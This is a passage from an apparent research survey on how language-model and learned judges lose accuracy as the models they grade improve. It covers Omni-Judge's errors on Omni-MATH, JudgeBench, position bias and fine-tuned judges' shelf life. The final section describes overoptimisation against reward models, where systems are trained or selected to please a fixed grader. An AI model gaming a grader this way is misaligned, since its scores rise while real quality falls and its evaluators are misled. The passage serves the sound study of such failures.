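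### Whether Soft-TIFA will drift more slowly

Replacing the detector with a question-answering model does not by itself prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen model, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version agreed well with people on generators older than itself and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people fell less. Kamath and colleagues suggest this is because a simple question about one atom depends less on the picture's overall look, but they say Soft-TIFA may also drift over a longer period.

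The experiment supports this expectation only weakly. The older versions of Qwen are also the weaker ones, and newer generators may make subtler mistakes, so some of VQAScore's decline could come from harder judgements rather than unfamiliar pictures. All three judges belong to one family. The version that Soft-TIFA now uses came out after all eight generators, so the experiment could not test it on later ones.

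Later work supports asking about each element of a prompt separately. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that rule something out, such as "a non-wooden bench". It compared eight question-answering judges with human labels on 600 pictures. Every judge agreed more with people when it answered a question about each element than when it judged the whole prompt at once. For Qwen3-VL-8B, chance-corrected agreement rose from 48.2 to 69.7, where 100 is perfect.

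The wording of the questions mattered almost as much, because splitting the prompt helps only if the judge can answer the resulting questions. When Elfatairy and colleagues asked whether the bench was "non-wooden" instead of whether it was wooden, the same judge's agreement fell to 54.1.

Model judges are particularly weak on questions about relations. On GenEval 2's verbs, such as "chasing", Soft-TIFA, with Qwen as the judge, gave Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini an average of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0. *UniGenBench++* (2025) found a similar problem when it compared a Gemini judge with people on 1,200 items, tracing 53% of their 168 disagreements to relations and combinations of elements. Such judges would give too little credit to a generator that improved mainly at drawing actions.

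The choice of judge also greatly affects the score. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained generators on half of GenEval 2's prompts and tested them on the other half. Before this training, a newer version of Qwen-Image scored 33.9 with the official Qwen judge and 50.4 with a judge from the InternVL family. The two judges ranked the three untrained generators in the same order, so they differed mostly in how high their scores were. The paper also reports scores from the original GenEval, to check that its gains did not depend on using related models for training and judging.

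A direct test of Soft-TIFA would repeat the human study with pictures from generators newer than its judge, but none of these studies did that. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) keeps producing new prompts so that developers cannot fit their generators to a known set. However, its evaluator stays fixed, and *DynT2I-Eval* acknowledges that the results still depend on it.

GenEval's failure may also have come less from using an object detector than from keeping one from 2023. Elfatairy and colleagues built a grader from newer parts, including a detector, a model that estimates depth and a successor to CLIP for colours and materials. Its agreement with people was 72.0, compared with 69.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 74.3 for a version four times larger. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favour, because they had tuned its thresholds on 140 of the same 600 pictures, and its prompts still name only COCO objects.

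## Omni-Judge: a small judge marking olympiad mathematics

Omni-Judge, a small language model that grades mathematics, has more help than GenEval's detector, which must judge from the picture alone whether it matches the prompt. Omni-Judge receives a problem, the correct answer and another model's solution, and only has to decide whether the solution's answer is equivalent to the correct one. Even so, by January 2026, fifteen months after its release, its errors were as large as the differences between leading models.

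### Omni-MATH and its judge

In October 2024, Gao, Song and colleagues published *Omni-MATH*, a set of 4,428 competition problems, because the best models were already solving about 95% of an older test called MATH. The strongest model they tried, OpenAI's o1-mini, solved 60.5% of the new problems.

In a random sample of 200 problems, about a quarter had answers, such as functions, groups of formulas or short texts, that a program could not easily extract and compare by fixed rules. Even a simple answer can take several forms. For one problem about positive integers, the reference answer is "m ≠ 1" and a model gave the equivalent "m ≥ 2". When Gao and colleagues marked o1-mini's answers with both a rule-based program and OpenAI's GPT-4o, the program rejected 545 of the answers GPT-4o accepted, or about a fifth.

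They therefore used GPT-4o as their main judge and built Omni-Judge as a cheaper one. According to its model card, *Omni-Judge*, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, on 17,618 of GPT-4o's verdicts. For each solution, Omni-Judge writes out the final answer, then a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, then a short justification.

On new problems, Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o 91.3% of the time. Agreement ranged from 82% to 96% depending on which model's solutions it was marking, with no clear trend as the models got stronger. Graduate students also marked 100 solutions. Omni-Judge agreed with the students on 86 of them, and GPT-4o agreed with the students on 98. Those solutions came from three models that solved 26% to 36% of Omni-MATH, so a judge that marked every solution wrong might have agreed with the students on nearly 70.

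Omni-Judge was good enough for comparing models in 2024, when scores on Omni-MATH ranged from 14% to 61%. It ranked the models it was tested on in the same order as GPT-4o did. It could not have solved most of the problems itself, since even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved only 24%.

### The audit of January 2026

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, cleaned the dataset before testing the judges. A mathematician read every problem twice, and the team edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that involved a picture, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were otherwise unusable. Five models from 2025 then answered the remaining 4,181. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, a newer and stronger judge, marked the same answers.

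| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99 | 86.87 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 83.47 | 84.53 | +1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43 | 89.93 | +6.50 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45 | 82.95 | +5.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93 | 79.29 | +4.36 |

Gemini ranked third when Omni-Judge was the judge, practically level with GPT-5 and 3.6 points behind Kimi, but first when GPT-5 mini was the judge, 3.1 points ahead of Kimi.

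For every model, the two judges' scores differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems. For GPT-5 and Kimi, the difference also changed direction there, so it partly cancels out in their overall scores. By subject, the judges differed most on calculus, followed by algebra.

### What the 96.4% measures

Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements to see which judge was wrong. Fourteen involved errors in the dataset. Of the 84 that the mathematicians could attribute to one judge's mistake, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 (96.4%) and GPT-5 mini in three.

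This rate covers only the answers on which the two judges disagreed, although Ballon and colleagues at one point shorten it to 96.4% "of the cases", which could suggest that Omni-Judge is almost always wrong. The judges agreed on 3,843 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, leaving 338 disagreements. If 81 of every 100 disagreements are clear errors by Omni-Judge, it made about 274 such errors, or 6.5% of all answers. Omni-Judge would then be right about 93% of the time. This assumes that both judges are right when they agree, which nobody checked.

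That is no worse than the agreement reported for Omni-Judge in 2024, but the models' scores are now much closer together. Under the worst-case rule of Dorner and colleagues, a judge that is right on 93.5% of answers is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their scores are more than 13 points apart. By GPT-5 mini's grading, the best and worst of these five models are 10.6 points apart, so the rule doesn't guarantee the order of any pair.

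GPT-5's nearly unchanged score also obscures how often Omni-Judge was wrong, because its false rejections and false acceptances nearly cancelled out. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and GPT-5 mini accepted about 44 more answers than Omni-Judge did. Omni-Judge therefore rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

The two kinds of error did not cancel for Gemini. If Omni-Judge had made each kind at the same rate on every model, it would have given Gemini about 87 instead of 83, and the ranking would have stayed the same. Its error rates must therefore differ between models. One reason may be that models word their answers differently. Another may be that some models' longer solutions did not fit within Omni-Judge's limit of 4,096 tokens, which covered its instructions, the problem and the solution together.

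The mathematicians checked disagreements only on GPT-5's answers, so Gemini's first place depends on GPT-5 mini having marked Gemini's answers as accurately. Favouritism probably doesn't explain the new ranking, because GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, yet GPT-5 gained much less from the change of judge than Gemini, DeepSeek or Claude did.

### Failures of equivalence checking

Omni-Judge was wrong in 86 of the 100 disagreements, counting those that involved dataset errors. In 75, it failed to assess equivalence, sometimes in easy cases. For a problem about water in a conical flask, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6. These are equal, but Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

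Others were hard. In one, GPT-5's answer and the reference were the two sides of this equation:

⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ = Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), summing over i from 1 to n

The half-brackets mean rounding up. For n = 4, the left side is 20/3 rounded up, which is 7, and the right side is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1, also 7. To show that the two sides always match, one can split the sum after the first k terms, where k is (n + 2)/3 rounded down. Those terms are the first k odd numbers, which add up to k². The remaining terms run from n − k down to 1 and add up to (n − k)(n − k + 1)/2. One then checks three cases, depending on the remainder when n is divided by 3. If n = 3m, for example, k = m and both sides equal 3m² + m.

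The mathematicians confirmed this equivalence with the help of several language models. GPT-5 mini had accepted the answer and Omni-Judge had rejected it.

Omni-Judge had little room to work through such an argument, because it gives its verdict before its justification and its output could not exceed 300 tokens. Ballon and colleagues had GPT-5 mini give its reasoning before its verdict. Their comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from a stronger model and how much from a better marking procedure.

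*RIMO* (Chen, Qin and Shu, 2025), published four months before the audit, includes an example of what can go wrong when a judge gives its verdict before its reasoning. The reference answer to an Omni-MATH problem was a single formula, and a model had written it as two, one for even n and one for odd n. GPT-4o marked the model's answer FALSE, then correctly derived that the two answers were identical, but still justified its verdict on the grounds that the form had to match exactly. Omni-Judge was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so it may have learned some mistakes of this kind.

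Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by rewriting 335 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad so that each has a single whole number as its answer. A problem that asked for all triples (a, b, c) with some property might now ask for the sum of a + b + c over all those triples. A program can then mark answers by comparing digits, however strong the model being marked is. But someone has to rewrite each problem first.

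### Why stronger models are harder to mark

Wrong answers are often easy to reject, as in the model card's example, where the solution arrives at 9216 and the reference is 6156. A weak model produces many answers like this, and most of its correct answers are to easy problems. A strong model also solves hard problems, so the judge more often has to recognise a correct answer that doesn't look like the reference. The model may have simplified the expression or found a more general form than the reference.

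Other graders of mathematics show the same pattern. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based programs often reject correct answers, especially as the models they mark become stronger. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such research, reports that judges trained for this work are more accurate than general language models but fail to recognize valid variants of an answer. On hard items, general models lose about 20 points of accuracy and the best systems lose about 8. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong judge during training matters most when answers are hard to verify.

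Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, had gpt-oss-120b solve the cleaned Omni-MATH problems alone in one attempt and in teams of several copies. Another copy of gpt-oss-120b marked the answers, and then Llama-3.1-70B marked the same answers.

| Solver | Problems passed | Answers on which the judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, one attempt | 56.8% | 4.4% |
| Team with a separate reviewer | 85.2% | 6.2% |
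| Team in open discussion | 89.2% | 6.6% |

Disagreement rose with the solver's strength, although the problems and the underlying model were the same. Part of the rise may have occurred because the teams could try again after the judge rejected an answer, which favours answers that the judge wrongly accepts. On the hardest four of the benchmark's ten difficulty levels, pairs of judges disagreed on 5% to 10% of the teams' answers, compared with 3% to 6% of all answers.

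### Wrong references and missing figures

GPT-5 mini was wrong in 12 of the 100 disagreements, and nine of those errors came from the dataset. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 correctly answered that the solutions are all the pairs for which m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), an infinite family. For example, the reference omits (9, 2), for which m² + n² = 85 and mn − 1 = 17, and 85 is 5 × 17.

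GPT-5 mini rejected the answer because its instructions were to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it on the grounds that GPT-5's solutions included the four listed pairs. This is a bad reason, because it would also apply to an answer that added false pairs to those four.

The number of wrong reference answers in Omni-MATH is unknown. Ballon and colleagues did not check the reference answers systematically. Eleven of the 100 disagreements involved a wrong or incomplete reference answer, but disagreements are not a representative sample, because judges that both follow a wrong reference answer agree with each other. The mathematicians did not examine such cases.

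Both judges also did badly on problems that should not have been in the dataset. Sixty-one problems originally came with a picture, which was usually missing. For 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it did not have enough information, and the mathematicians confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Another 54 problems asked for an estimate. For one of these, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's rules, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong because it was not the exact number.

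A more capable judge might not fix this. Each judge's instructions were to decide whether an answer matched the reference, and these answers didn't. Neither judge had a way to report that a problem was unanswerable or that an answer deserved partial credit.

A reference answer still helps a judge a great deal when it is correct and easy to compare with the answer being judged. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about solar cells, for which a program could compute the correct answers. Claude Opus gave the right verdict 99.4% of the time when it was given the correct answers. Judging was far less accurate without them, and having them made more difference than the choice of judge.

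### Reporting dataset, model and judge together

Ballon and colleagues conclude that a benchmark result near saturation is a property of a "triplet (dataset, model, judge)", and that researchers should treat it as one. In practice, papers that report scores on Omni-MATH already mark it in quite different ways:

- *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses an algebra program, then compares the text of the answers, and turns to a language model only as a fallback.
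- *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) accepts an answer if either of two rule-based programs does.
- *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) drops problems that depend on a figure or whose reference describes a family of solutions.

A reader who compared scores from these papers would partly be comparing their graders. Naming the judge in each paper would prevent that mistake and takes almost no effort.

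*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with several judges on another set of hard mathematics questions. The ranking of the models was fairly stable, but one model's score ranged from 59.6% to 69.2% depending on the judge. *Interactive Benchmarks* keeps a single judge for comparability but recommends reporting how much the results depend on it.

The judge can also affect which problems a benchmark contains. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) built a test from the cleaned Omni-MATH by keeping the 1,382 problems on which Qwen2.5-32B, judging its own answers, marked all 128 attempts wrong. Some of these problems are too hard for the model. Others may have a wrong reference answer, or correct attempts that the judge failed to recognise, and choosing problems this way would concentrate such errors in the test.

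Reporting the triplet shows that a score depends on the judge, but not which judge is right. The audit's two columns of scores could not settle whether Gemini belonged first or third. The best evidence of its rank came from the mathematicians' labels, so a report that names its judge would be more useful if it also gave the judge's accuracy on answers from the models being tested.

Ballon and colleagues also recommend using several judges on contested answers and allowing verdicts other than right and wrong. Extra judges would probably have helped with the sum and its closed form, but they would not have helped with 27 of GPT-5's 28 replies about missing pictures. Both judges rejected those, so they would not have counted as contested.

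## GPT-4 and specially trained judges scoring newer language models

Omni-Judge had reference answers, but most chatbot requests don't come with any. In 2023, researchers began using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to judge chatbots' responses without reference answers.

### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. In one, the model being tested writes a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge's prompt contains the question and either two models' answers to compare or one answer to score from 1 to 10. For mathematics, the prompt can also include a worked solution.

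"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared GPT-4's choices with about 3,000 votes by experts and another 3,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The answers came from early-2023 models such as LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, so this result does not show how well GPT-4 would judge models stronger than itself.

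AlpacaEval, also from 2023, has 805 instructions. It reports a model's win rate, the share of instructions on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline model's. Arena-Hard does the same with more difficult requests from Chatbot Arena. The second version of AlpacaEval uses the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. The original Arena-Hard uses the same judge, but its baseline is the March 2023 GPT-4.

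Public models were clearly stronger than these judges by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. On JudgeBench, a test of judging ability, o1-preview scored 75%, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4 Turbo.

Researchers nevertheless kept using the benchmarks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes papers that call a method better because it scores 7.4 rather than 7.2 on MT-Bench. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2025 papers among the many that compare models with a fixed baseline. These are examples rather than a count, so the evidence of continued use is weaker than it is for BLEU.

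The baseline model can become outdated, as the judge can. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 models as the baseline for Arena-Hard's second version, which has 750 requests. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, they compared each resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline, with a Kendall's tau of 0.32, while the best baseline reached 0.58. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the requests, so comparing models with o3 on those requests did not help rank them. Very weak baselines also did badly, because almost every model beats them. A baseline chosen from among the best models should therefore become more useful as newer models approach its level, then less useful as they surpass it.

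### Bias and weakness

The MT-Bench study also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges for bias, meaning a tendency to favour answers for an irrelevant reason. To measure position bias, it used pairs of very similar answers, made by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

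The study measured length bias by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list, which made them longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The evidence of self-preference was less clear. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

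A biased judge may still be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and researchers can correct for some biases. For instance, they can show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if it picks the same answer twice. Swapping the order does not help when a judge is too weak to tell which answer is better.

In 20 trials on ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. This fell to six times when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and to three when the prompt included a worked solution. GPT-4 could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it, so a model that can do a task may still judge it badly.

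Length bias seems to have shrunk since then. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers (below 0.011 for every judge). They used only one prompt and warn that other prompts might give different results.

Position bias still varies widely among judges. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B's choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, giving nearly identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran it again. A judge can repeat the same mistake every time, so repeatability is poor evidence of accuracy.

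### JudgeBench: one right answer and one wrong

Human preferences are a poor standard for hard questions because people may not notice that a plausible answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore built JudgeBench from questions with known answers in four areas: general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. This gave 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, in much the same style.

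Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a failure. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with Arena-Hard's prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first.

Tan and colleagues describe the lower figure as no better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. A judge would score 50% if it picked one answer at random and kept to it when the order changed. A judge that guessed afresh each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. GPT-4o could therefore tell the right answer from the wrong one on more pairs than the comparison with 50% suggests, though it still failed on nearly half.

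The pairs were also unusually hard for GPT-4o, because each one matched a wrong answer of its own with its correct answer to the same question. Tan and colleagues checked this by building a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude scored 64.3% on the original pairs but 44.8% on the second set, where GPT-4o scored 53.9%. The reasoning that leads a model to a wrong answer probably also makes that answer look right when the model judges it. Self-preference cannot explain Claude's lower score on the second set, because Claude wrote both answers in each pair.

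Models that solved more problems were broadly better judges. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both. The two abilities were much less closely matched within individual subjects. GPT-4o judged 75.0% of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the questions, while in coding it judged 59.5% correctly and solved 73.8%. Models trained to reason at length before answering judged much more accurately overall, and the best, o3-mini, reached 80.9%.

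### Twenty-one judges on three tests

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives results for six of the judges. The first column shows how often each judge agreed with people on MT-Bench, leaving out ties. The other columns show chance-corrected agreement (kappa).

| Judge | MT-Bench, agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
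|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |

Two years of progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 made little difference to judges' scores on MT-Bench but nearly doubled kappa on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench. MT-Bench probably separates judges poorly because people agree with each other on only about 80% of its comparisons, which keeps even an excellent judge from scoring much higher. Agreement of just over 80% on this test justified using GPT-4 as a judge in 2023. Nearly every judge now reaches that level, including some that often pick the wrong answer to hard questions.

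Many judges were also less consistent on the harder test. Norman and colleagues measured how often 16 of the judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. The median rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and seven judges changed their verdicts at least 1.5 times as often on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench, changing their verdicts 0.58 times as often as on MT-Bench.

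This suggests that position bias can be a sign of a weak judge. A judge that sees no difference in quality between two answers may choose based on their order, whereas one that can tell which is correct has less reason to. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in several of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models may judge better in normal use.

### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

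Developers can also train a small model specifically to judge, as they did with Omni-Judge. Such a judge has to learn from the outputs of existing models but will mostly score later ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mismatch matters.

The study used nine models and DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. The four weaker models, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The five stronger models, which were mostly newer and included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. As in JudgeBench, each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and a judge had to pick the right one with the answers shown in both orders.

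Singh and colleagues trained three judges, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. They never trained a judge on its own base model's answers. GPT-4o supplied sample verdicts with explanations, which the researchers used in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the correct verdicts.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour a correct verdict over an incorrect one for the same pair.
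- The third recipe combines the two.

Each training set had about 70,000 examples, and each test set about 2,500 pairs.

All nine combinations of judge and training recipe did worse on the stronger models' answers after training on the weaker models' answers, losing 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points (3.6 on average). Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points (4.1 on average). SFT gained the least from this, at most 2 points.

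The average drop was smaller in the reverse case. When grading the weaker models' answers, judges trained on the stronger models' answers scored an average of 1.1 points lower than judges trained on the weaker models' answers, with differences ranging from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher. Singh and colleagues report similar patterns on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields.

An earlier version of the study, *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives the accuracies behind these differences. The table shows the accuracies for DPO on problems the judges had not seen in training. "Weaker" and "stronger" refer to the models whose answers the judge scored.

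| Answers used in training | Llama-3.1-8B: weaker | Llama-3.1-8B: stronger | Ministral-8B: weaker | Ministral-8B: stronger | Mistral-24B: weaker | Mistral-24B: stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 27.8 | 33.8 | 29.1 | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Weaker models' | 39.4 | 33.9 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Stronger models' | 39.6 | 40.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Weaker, then stronger | 40.1 | 37.2 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 66.8 | 66.1 |

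In the first row, all three judges did 3 to 5 points worse on the stronger models' answers even without any training, so outdated training can't be the whole explanation. Those answers were harder to judge, and training on weaker models' answers didn't remove the difficulty. Some of it may come from the problems, since a pair needs at least one wrong answer and the problems that a strong model gets wrong tend to be harder. But training on the stronger models' answers reversed the gap for all three DPO judges, so up-to-date examples do help.

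Judges often lost more accuracy when the problems were new than when the models they graded were stronger. Singh and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on new answers to problems it had seen in training with its accuracy on answers to unfamiliar problems. Accuracy was lower on the unfamiliar problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A judge trained on a benchmark's questions could therefore look much more accurate on that benchmark than it would be elsewhere.

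### What continual training restored

Retraining a judge from scratch for each new generation of models takes a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues also tried a method that takes less. They trained the DPO judges, which had already learned from weaker models' answers, for one more pass over the stronger models' answers. The last row of the table shows the results.

The update narrowed the gap between each of the three judges' accuracy on weaker models' answers and its accuracy on stronger models' answers. On the stronger models' answers, it raised accuracy by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, but did not raise it for Ministral-8B. Ministral-8B's gap narrowed only because it became less accurate on the weaker models' answers.

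After such an update, all three judges were still about 4 points less accurate on the stronger models' answers than judges trained on those answers from the start. This contradicts Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage of full retraining "largely disappears" for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. The results also depended on the DPO setting, and with a different one, Mistral-24B ended up 3 points less accurate on the stronger models' answers than before the update. The update used only one extra pass, compared with three in full training, so a longer update might recover more accuracy.

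### Small gains and bunched scores

Anand analysed 350,000 judgements to find out how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between systems and how much has other causes. One of these is a particular judge's liking for a particular system, perhaps for its style. Adding questions evens out the luck of which questions a benchmark contains, but the judge's liking stays the same. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability can therefore rise only to

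σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

where σₛ² is the variance between systems and σₛⱼ² is the variance due to judges' liking for particular systems. A reliability of 1 would mean that scores reflected only the systems, and researchers commonly aim for at least 0.8. For MT-Bench's questions, the limit was 0.798 with a panel of six current judges, which means that σₛⱼ² was about a quarter the size of σₛ². With three more judges, including an older model and a deliberately weak one, the limit fell to 0.600.

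Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers, all smaller than the smallest difference the benchmark could reliably detect. Differences between ten frontier models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets Anand tested.

Asking the judge to compare two answers instead of scoring each one raised the limit to 0.986, so a single judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was only about 7 points, so position bias could look like progress in a study that showed the answers in only one order.

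Judges' scores can also saturate, bunching near the maximum. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Preserving What Matters* while choosing a model to summarise business documents. A language-model judge scored eight models' summaries of 445 contracts on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' average scores for avoiding invented content differed by at most 0.00225. On three public collections of long documents, five models' overall scores ranged from 9.00 to 9.55 out of 10.

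Such similar scores might be correct if the models were equally good. Fahimi and colleagues had no human preferences to test this, but they checked how many details about the people, organisations and other entities in each contract survived in the summary. GPT-4.1-mini kept 46% and GPT-4o only 14%. The judge's completeness scores partly reflected this difference, with GPT-4.1-mini highest at 0.89 and GPT-4o lowest at 0.71. Scores were closest together on qualities such as not making things up, where all eight models may have been nearly perfect.

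The near-perfect scores are still open to doubt. When Fahimi and colleagues had models summarise groups of documents in 100 words, the judge's scores for avoiding invention fell by about 5 points out of 10. They attribute this to the judge treating omitted details as unsupported claims. If so, the judge was not reliably measuring invention.

Weaker judges may make bunching worse by marking generously. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several judges score the same office work, such as spreadsheets and reports, produced by 32 combinations of models and the software that runs them. Less capable judges gave higher scores, probably because they missed faults that a stronger judge would have penalized. By contrast, most of Omni-Judge's errors on strong models were rejections of correct answers.

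The capable judges in Zhong and colleagues' study still agreed on which systems ranked near the top and bottom. They disagreed most about the middle of the ranking, and more about work they judged from images than about text. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a rank correlation with human scores of −0.26 on 24 visual items, compared with 0.79 on 24 text items.

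## Systems trained or selected to please a fixed grader

Most of the graders described so far fell behind because systems improved for unrelated reasons. A grader can also fail because developers use its score as a target. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by selecting images that lowered FID without looking any better. In ordinary development, it can happen whenever a team trains a system to score well or keeps the highest-scoring of many outputs. Both methods favour outputs that the grader overrates as well as good ones. Overoptimisation occurs when the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

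### Reward models

A reward model is a learned grader that developers use in training. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a network learns to score the preferred response higher. The network then grades responses in place of the people. In best-of-n sampling, a system writes *n* responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the system's weights so that it writes high-scoring responses more often.

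*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise a model against a fixed grader before its output gets worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used scores from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

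One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten responses to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Single questions therefore don't always follow the average trend, and the gold model is itself bad at grading riddles. The experiment shows how optimisation makes a proxy's scores diverge from those of the gold model used to train it, but it doesn't measure any further gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

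### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the system's responses had moved from those of the starting model. Their measure, *d*, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. The average gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed this curve:

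R = d(α − βd)

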